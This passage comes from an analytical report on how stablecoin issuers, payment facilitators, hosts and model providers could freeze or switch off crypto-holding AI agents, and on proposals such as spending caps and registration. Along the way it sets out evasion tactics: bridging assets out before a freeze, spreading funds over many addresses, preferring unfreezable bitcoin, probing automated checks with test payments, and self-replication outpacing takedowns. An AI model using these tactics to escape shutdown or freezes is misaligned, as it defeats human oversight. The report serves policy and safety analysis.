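Marino and Juels describe how developers can avoid relying on one machine by running agents on Oasis, a blockchain network whose computers have this kind of hardware. Unplugging one of those computers might not stop such an agent.

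### How an x402 payment works

Agents can pay for data and computing through x402, the standard that lets a server charge for a single request. A payment has five steps:

1. The agent's software asks a server for something, such as a page of market data.
2. The server replies with the web's code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The software signs an authorisation for that amount to that recipient and repeats the request.
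4. A facilitator, a company that processes these payments, checks the signature, sends the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server delivers the data.

The agent therefore needs no ether for fees, but it needs the facilitator. The facilitator can refuse the payment, but it can't raise the amount or redirect the money, because the signature covers the amount and the recipient. Airre and Lijour note that facilitators can screen for sanctions without changing the agent.

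Three facilitators handled 71% of x402 activity in mid-May 2026, and Coinbase's handled about a third, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found that twenty wallets relayed nine in ten x402 payments on Base in August 2026, and that a single wallet had funded all twenty. Bitquery couldn't tell who owned them.

*Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge's (2026) analysis for TRM Labs, puts USDC's share of the value paid through x402 at 99.6%. Circle's blacklist therefore covers nearly all of these payments. USDC dominates partly because early versions of the standard relied on a kind of authorisation that USDC supports and USDT doesn't. An agent that pays from an Agentic Wallet on Base may also depend on Coinbase as its wallet provider, its facilitator and the builder of the network.

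### How much agents spend

Hodge counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon from May 2025 to September 2026, an average of 26 cents. Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like spending by AI agents. The true figure could be higher, because Hodge treated varied prices as a sign of an agent and would miss one that keeps buying the same service.

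*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments on Base up to June 2026. About 85% stayed within one wallet or a group of linked wallets. Faking the entire count would have cost only about $356,000 in network fees, which the facilitators would have paid. Ling and colleagues estimate that independent trade was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The range is wide because they couldn't identify most of the recipients.

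Bitquery's figure of $2.6 billion for August 2026 is far higher because it includes every USDC payment on five chains that used the same kind of authorisation. One contract on Arbitrum that moves USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of it. Bitquery says agents on Base and Polygon moved only about $57,000. This is probably too low, because the whole sum came from one group of wallets on Polygon, and a wallet on Base that paid 0.7 cents about three times a second would have added about $55,000. Even double the published figure would be tiny for a month.

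### Switching off an agent without touching the blockchain

The company that supplies an agent's model can stop the agent from choosing further payments. Under its terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, OpenAI can suspend access at any time and for any reason. The agent's key would still work, but its software might have no way to decide what to sign unless it could switch to another model.

An agent's creator can avoid this risk with a downloadable model such as Llama, but then somebody has to run it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 35 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to four bits per parameter, more than the 32 gigabytes recommended for an Ethereum node.

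A cloud host can shut down the agent's server, as Hetzner did to the Solana validators. If the key is on an ordinary server, the host's staff may also be able to copy it and spend the money. Secure hardware is meant to stop them from copying the key, but the host can still shut down the server.

The maker of the secure hardware has less direct power. Intel couldn't have stopped tee_hee from signing a payment, but outsiders had reason to believe the key was sealed only because Intel had certified the chip. If Intel withdrew its certification, perhaps after researchers found a flaw, services that check it might refuse to deal with the agent. A serious enough flaw could also expose the key.

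X can suspend an agent's account without affecting its coins. Losing the account could end the income of an agent like Truth Terminal, whose wealth came from attention on X. The administrators of Cock.li, which hosted tee_hee's mailbox, could presumably also have opened the mailbox and reset the agent's X password. Anyone who took over the mailbox of an agent with a Coinbase wallet might be able to log in to the wallet and spend up to its limits.

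None of these actions is recorded on the blockchain, so someone looking only at the blockchain can't tell an agent whose model provider has cut it off from one that has nothing to buy.

### How many agents are beyond human control

Nobody has a reliable count of agents that hold real funds and that no human can override. Marino and Juels cite a 2024 estimate of up to a million AI agents using blockchains, but the estimate doesn't show who held the agents' keys. Base has claimed more than 480,000 agents on x402, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. Ling and colleagues found 491,587 paying addresses on Base, so the 480,000 are probably addresses, and one operator can create thousands of those.

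Registrations are also a poor guide to how many AI agents hold crypto. ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents that launched in January 2026, had about 173,000 entries on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base by mid-May. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a valid file and a working service for only 3% of the entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Chain and 15% on Base. That comes to about 12,000 agents, and even those may not hold any money. Registration is also voluntary, so the registry would miss agents whose creators wanted to avoid attention.

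A blockchain shows that a signature is valid, but not whether a person, a company or a sealed chip produced it. To prove that no human could override an agent, its creators would have to show that they had kept no copy of the key, that they had no way to recover it, and that no single company could switch off the machine or the model. tee_hee's builders published unusually strong evidence about the key, but they could still shut the agent down.

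## What the chokepoints would do to an AI-controlled treasury

If an AI agent has its own keys and nobody can override it, people can act against it only through the services it uses. What they can do depends mostly on which assets the agent owns and where it keeps them.

### A treasury of $10 million

An imaginary agent has $10 million and spends $200,000 a month on computing, data and human contractors. It holds $6 million in USDC on Ethereum, $2 million in ether on a layer-2 network with a security council, $1 million in ether in a lending protocol, and $1 million in bitcoin. The last column of the table assumes it also earns $150,000 a month, so it draws only $50,000 a month from its savings.

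| What happens | What the agent can still spend | Runway without income | Runway with income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | 50 months | 200 months |
| Circle freezes the USDC | $4 million | 20 months | 80 months |
| The council also takes the layer-2 ether | $2 million | 10 months | 40 months |
| The lending administrators also pause the market | $1 million | 5 months | 20 months |
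| Suppliers also refuse payment | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the agent still has its bitcoin and a working key, but nobody will sell it anything.

Circle's freeze would remove 30 of the treasury's 50 months of funding, and only one company has to act. The later steps are harder to arrange. Arbitrum's council needs nine signatures and has taken ether only from thieves. Pausing the lending market would lock out all its other users along with the agent, and the agent would get its deposit back when the pause ended. In practice, a campaign against the agent might well stop after Circle's freeze.

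The order also matters, because the agent can see the first freeze. It could move its ether off the layer-2 network through a bridge within minutes and, if it has no debt, withdraw its deposit from the lending protocol in one transaction. Arbitrum's council took three and a half hours to act after the Binance theft, so an agent that reacted to Circle's freeze would probably keep $4 million, or 20 months of runway. If the council acted first, the agent could sell its USDC. The runway would fall to five months only if three separate groups acted at nearly the same time.

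Income can matter more than savings. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, treat an agent as self-funding once its expected revenue R covers its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(fees) + C(retries)

The last term is money wasted on failed attempts. If the imaginary agent earned $200,000 a month, freezing its savings would leave it poorer but still running. Circle's contract would reject payments to the frozen address, but the agent could give its customers a new address. To stop the agent, people would then have to find and freeze each new address or cut off its suppliers.

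Qu and colleagues doubted in April 2026 that agents could earn a steady living. They cited the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. The best agent had completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. That evidence is out of date, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The index doesn't subtract what the agent spent on the work, so the score doesn't show that the agent made a profit.

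### The same sum in ether and bitcoin

If the agent holds $6 million in ether on Ethereum and $4 million in bitcoin, the first three interventions have no effect, and its runway stays at 50 months until suppliers refuse to deal with it.

This treasury is safer from freezes but more exposed to falling prices. In the three weeks of November when ether fell 29% and bitcoin 25%, it would have shrunk to $7.3 million, enough to pay 36 months of bills. The mixed treasury would still have covered 44 months. If the agent swapped coins for USDC just before paying each month's bills, the issuer could freeze at most $200,000, or 2% of the original treasury.

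Suppliers are harder to coordinate than the table suggests. Qu and colleagues name services that already sell access to AI models for crypto, and say that some cloud services sell access to servers the same way. If the agent could use any of ten hosts, and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing it, the chance that all ten refused would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 50 hosts it would be about 0.5%. A law that bound them all would work much better than separate decisions, at least in the countries that enforced it.

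### The share that somebody can stop

The expected share of a treasury that people can stop is

S = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ

where wᵢ is asset i's share of the treasury and pᵢ is the chance that someone able to stop it acts in time. If everyone with such a power succeeded, S would be 90% for the mixed treasury. For the native one it would be zero, unless validators or miners joined in.

Somebody has to notice the agent, link its addresses to it, have a legal basis for acting, and act before the money moves. So pᵢ is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. The values below are guesses, meant only to show how the formula behaves.

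| Asset | Share | Detection | Attribution | Legal basis | Speed | pᵢ | Share × pᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDC | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 10.8% |
| Layer-2 ether | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.5% |
| Ether in the lending protocol | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| Bitcoin | 10% | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0% |

The total is 11.5%, or $1.15 million, but the agent would rarely lose that amount. The same detection and attribution apply to every asset here, and they succeed together only a quarter of the time, so nobody stops anything in the other three quarters.

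Under these guesses, the total would double to 23% if attribution were certain, but would rise only to 12.7% if Circle always acted in time. In the Binance theft, by contrast, everyone soon knew whose money it was, so the outcome depended mostly on speed. Issuers froze about 78% of the stolen stablecoins.

An AI agent is hard to detect when there is no victim to report it, and many supposed agents may be people. A study of more than 1,900 projects, described in The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*, found no clear evidence on most platforms that an AI was trading on its own. OECD's *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026), an automated summary of press reports, attributes 176 million payments to agents. Hodge's and Ling's studies of similar payments suggest that much of this traffic is not agent payments.

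Investigators have to link every address to the agent before all its USDC can be frozen. If the agent spread its USDC evenly over 20 addresses and investigators found eight, Circle could freeze $2.4 million instead of the full $6 million. Qu and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves. If all the copies use one wallet, a single freeze hits them all, but if each has its own, investigators have to find every wallet.

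The legal basis depends on what an order asks for. ICIJ reports that in August 2025 a Wisconsin court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC taken from a scam victim, and Circle did so immediately. In December a judge ordered it to cancel those tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff. Circle said it had no way to do that. Prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanour, and Circle asked the court to dismiss the charge. A freeze doesn't return a victim's money, but it is enough to stop an AI agent from spending the frozen tokens.

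Software can respond faster than a person during the gap between Tether's two signatures on Tron. A program can watch for the first signature all night and move the tokens in seconds, while a person may be asleep.

### Autonomy, anonymity and automaticity

Marino and Juels, in a paper they first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, argue that crypto opens routes to harm that ordinary money does not:

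- Autonomy: nobody can stop an agent's payments or delete a contract it has published.
- Anonymity: an address has no name attached, so people may not know which agent caused a harm, or that an agent was involved at all.
- Automaticity: a contract pays as soon as its conditions are met, so strangers can work for an agent without trusting it.

In the paper's running example, someone tells an agent to increase its crypto, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract keeps attracting victims even if somebody switches the agent off. The agent then uses some of the proceeds to offer a bounty for a crime.

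They write that on a blockchain "accounts can never be frozen". That is nearly true of native assets on a base chain but false of stablecoins, which make up most of the money in the example treasury.

Whether the pyramid scheme can be frozen also depends on which asset it accepts. If victims pay in USDC, Circle can blacklist the contract. If they pay in ether, the contract keeps working, but the scheme needs a constant supply of recruits, and most would probably arrive through a website that a host can take down. The bounty contract can't detect whether a crime has happened, so somebody has to report it, and an oracle's operators could refuse to do so.

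The argument about anonymity holds up best. Every power in this report that targets a single holder needs that holder's address, and an agent that trades quietly to build up resources may look like any other trader.

Marino and Juels also distinguish agents whose developers give them a wallet from agents that learn to use crypto by themselves. Developers can build spending limits or a second signature into a wallet they supply. They can't do that for a wallet they don't know about, so outside chokepoints matter most for agents that nobody meant to give money to.

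### "Unstoppable autonomous agents"

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), examines the same danger. The survey, which the University of Bern (2026) announced on 8 June, defines unstoppable autonomous agents as "autonomous agents that cannot be shut down". Somebody might release one on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its restrictions and copy itself. Juels belongs to IC3 and co-edited the survey, so it is not an independent check on his earlier paper.

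The survey cites research in which models made working copies of themselves on one machine. Copying themselves to outside servers was harder. In tests by Black and colleagues, models could rent a server or write a program that spreads, but couldn't complete the whole process, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. Those tests used older models, so they are weak evidence of what the newest ones can do.

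Under the survey's definition, an agent doesn't need a wallet. In a chapter on misconceptions, Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet only lets an agent pay without asking. They say it doesn't make the agent more intelligent, and whoever runs the agent's servers can still switch it off.

Money does help an agent outlast its hosts. Qu and colleagues' condition for survival is that the agent starts new copies faster than others remove them:

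λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

Suppose hosts remove four copies of the agent a month and it can afford to start five, so the number of copies grows. If a freeze halves the agent's budget, it can afford only two or three a month, and the number falls. A freeze can therefore turn growth into decline without reaching all of the money.

Allen and colleagues write that decentralised systems have no operator who can suspend an agent or reverse its payment. The same exception applies here for stablecoins, which agents mostly use, and they mention freezes by Circle and Tether a few pages earlier in their survey.

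The survey proposes spending caps and circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast. The imaginary agent spends about $6,700 on a normal day, so a breaker set at $20,000 would allow routine payments but stop a sudden attempt to empty the wallet. The breaker has to be built into the wallet beforehand, and the survey does not settle how to detect and shut down an agent without one.

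Qu and colleagues think that control by companies and governments "affects prevalence, not existence". They are probably right, since nobody can rule out one agent with a bitcoin key and a willing host. But the number of agents and the size of their funds still matter. An agent with $1 million can buy far less computing than one with $10 million, and a few such agents are easier to track than thousands. Qu and colleagues reply that even rare agents could do a lot of damage if they can copy themselves, as early malware did.

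### Access to money as an off switch

Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, is more hopeful about chokepoints. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank's staff blog that gives his own views, not the Bank's, he says an agent spread across cloud services may have no single physical off switch. He argues that payments are easier to control because a few large institutions handle most of them and can measure, detect and refuse them. Withdrawing an agent's access to payments could then work as a "kill switch".

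Denton suggests a two-tier financial system. People would keep the freedom they have now, while wallets that agents control would face separate rules. Regulators could require registration, limit what an agent buys or how much it spends, send unusual payments for review, and prepare to cut an agent off in an emergency. They could relax the rules if the fears proved exaggerated.

With a cap of $50,000 a month, the imaginary agent could pay a quarter of its bills. The cap would work well for an agent whose owner had registered it. An unregistered agent would look like a person, so companies would have to make people prove they are human to keep it out of the human tier.

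Denton accepts that AI agents could use crypto, but expects them to need exchanges and predicts that large central players will emerge even in decentralised networks. Tether's and Circle's dominance of stablecoins supports this prediction. Marino and Juels think a careful agent could get around such companies' controls. Who is right depends on whether enough sellers of computing will accept ether or bitcoin, as some do now.

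Denton also claims that an AI without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale. This seems too strong. Allen and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help, and an agent that breaks into servers doesn't need money to rent them.

### Who is liable when an agent pays

Companies are more likely to stop an agent's payment if they could be punished for letting it through. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) discusses an American company whose agent makes a routine payment to a sanctioned address. The US Treasury's sanctions office can fine the company even if nobody there knew about the violation, though it considers whether the company had controls and reported the mistake. Criminal charges require knowledge or intent, but a company that deliberately avoids checking can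 face them.

Lawyers disagree about whether software can legally be an "agent", because agency normally requires consent. Enzer and colleagues expect the authorities to skip that question and ask who controlled the payment, who knew about the risk and who benefited.

| Who | What could make them liable |
|---|---|
| The person or company that deployed the agent | They funded the wallet, set its limits or profited |
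| A wallet company | It signed the payment or failed to screen it |
| A stablecoin issuer | It could have blocked the address |
| Founders or a DAO behind a contract | They could still have stopped the transaction |
| Authors of code that nobody can change | Probably little |

Authorities would first try to hold the deployer liable. If the deployer has disappeared, they can only pursue the companies that could have refused the payment. That risk gives those companies a reason to turn away agents with no known owner, so liability itself becomes a chokepoint.

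US rules on virtual currency businesses are a poor fit for an agent with no owner. Allen and colleagues explain that since 2013 the US Treasury's financial crime office has regulated businesses that exchange or issue virtual currency, but not people who merely use it. An agent that pays suppliers from its own wallet looks like a user. Prosecutors charged the developers of Tornado Cash by arguing that they ran a business. The survey asks "who is the operator?" when an agent pays for a service, launches it and maintains it.

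Courts have so far looked for a human or a company to hold liable. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida case in which a judge let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers. They also consider giving agents a limited legal personality, so that a court could fine one or require it to carry insurance. Developers could use such an agent to avoid liability, so Qu and colleagues would keep them liable and also let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds. But they also note that nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the protocol level, which limits this remedy. It would work on the imaginary agent's USDC, but a court would have no one to order to hand over the bitcoin.

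Uncertainty about liability may slow the adoption of AI agents. Industry speakers quoted in The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026) named it among the biggest hurdles.

### An agent that breaks no rule

Circle normally waits for a legal order before freezing funds, and an agent that pays its bills, steals nothing and avoids sanctioned addresses gives it little ground for a freeze. Tether's terms let it freeze funds at its own discretion, as AMLBot notes.

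A court can issue such an order against a holder who isn't a criminal. On 23 March 2026 Circle froze the USDC in 16 business wallets under a sealed order in a US civil case. According to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026), the wallets belonged to casinos, currency brokers and payment processors that were not under sanctions or identified as hackers, and Circle gave them no warning. But someone still had to persuade a judge, and few people would have reason to sue an agent that had harmed nobody.

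New laws could provide the missing legal ground. Wu (2026) observes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the people who wrote crypto rules didn't anticipate software that makes payments with no human involved. If Denton's registration became compulsory, running an unregistered agent would itself be a violation.

Whether anyone should freeze a law-abiding agent is a separate question. Marino and Juels worry about an agent that earns money lawfully in order to do harm later, and freezing its funds after the harm would be too late to prevent it. But taking a lawful business's money because of what it might do is hard to defend. A spending cap seems a better compromise, because it limits what the agent can do each month without taking its money.

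### Issuers' profits and dependent customers

Issuers want agents as customers. Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) describes Circle and Stripe as racing to build payment systems for them. A company that hopes to process millions of agents' payments may be reluctant to adopt strict rules that would send those agents to a competitor. Public backlash may also make an issuer hesitate to freeze a wallet. *Circle Faces Backlash After Allegedly Freezing Unrelated Crypto Wallets* (Oramas, 2026) reports that Circle's shares fell 25% after the March freeze, though other news may have contributed.

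The interest that issuers earn on their reserves gives them no reason to avoid a freeze, because they keep earning it after they freeze the tokens. At 4% interest, Circle would earn $240,000 a year on the dollars behind the agent's $6 million, frozen or not. At the same rate, the reserves behind the $2.66 billion of stablecoins that issuers froze on the night of the Binance theft would earn about $290,000 a day. According to ICIJ, New York prosecutors told senators that this income gives Circle a motive to freeze stolen tokens but not to return the money.

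Rules that bind every issuer would remove much of the fear of losing business, and a single agent's fees are small compared with a penalty for breaking sanctions. Companies can also sell controls as a product. Brooks (2026), in *Tether backs Mural to build guardrails for AI payments*, reports that Tether has put $15 million into Mural, a company that builds limits and identity checks for AI payments. Cautious owners will pay for such controls, but an agent trying to escape its owner will not.

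An agent with many customers is harder to freeze. If half of its USDC were deposits from 10,000 small businesses that had each paid $300 in advance, a freeze would also lock up their $3 million. Such collateral damage is plausible, since one of the 16 addresses that Circle froze in March was a contract serving a bridge between blockchains.

Circle can't blacklist an address for USDC and still allow refunds from it. If Circle unblocked the address to allow refunds, the agent could send the money elsewhere. Circle could instead leave the tokens frozen and issue new ones to the customers, as it may do for Binance. Requiring agents to keep customers' deposits at a separate address from the start would be simpler. Even then, the customers would lose the service, and the more customers the agent had, the more pressure Circle would face to leave it alone. Regulators would find it much easier to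 set limits while the agent was small.

### When software does the checking

People can't review agents' payments one by one. If software flagged one in a thousand of the 176 million payments in the OECD's summary, staff would have 176,000 to examine. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about seven years of full-time work. So companies will automate most of the checks, and an agent could make small test payments to learn what passes.

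If the agent and the checker run on similar AI models, they may also make the same mistakes. Allen and colleagues note that even different models tend to fail in similar ways, and that prompts which defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. Marino and Juels expect that agents could trick people into approving payments without much thought, so requiring a person's final approval doesn't fully solve the problem.

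Automation also helps people trying to freeze funds, since software can trace money and hold a payment faster than any committee. Enzer and colleagues recommend programs that pause a suspicious payment, record the reason and pass it to a person. It would be sensible to let software impose short holds and leave long freezes to people who must justify them. Tether already requires several officials to sign a freeze, but this protects against a faulty automated check only if the officials look at the evidence themselves.

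### Freezes that hit people

Powers built to stop AI agents would also work on people. Oramas reports that the investigator ZachXBT said Circle's March action might be "the single most incompetent freeze" in a career of more than five years. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) warns that some of the wallets issuers targeted in October didn't belong to hackers, and that anyone who receives tainted money could be next. *Crypto* (Santi, 2026) calls the system private justice with no judge or deadline.

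A search for AI-controlled wallets could flag mostly people. Suppose one wallet in a thousand belongs to an agent, and a test catches 90% of agents but also flags 1% of people. Among a million wallets, it would flag 900 that belong to agents and 9,990 that belong to people, so more than nine in ten flagged wallets would be human-owned. Freezing wallets on the test result alone would be indefensible, although the result might justify asking a holder for more information.

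Some of the usual safeguards for people don't suit agents. If Circle had to warn a holder before a freeze, a business such as Conduit could object in time, but an agent would use the warning to move its money in seconds. A deadline after the freeze would avoid this. For example, the law could require Circle to release the tokens after 14 days unless a judge had confirmed the freeze. A company frozen by mistake might then miss one payroll instead of losing a year's business, and an agent would get its money back if nobody could make a case against it.
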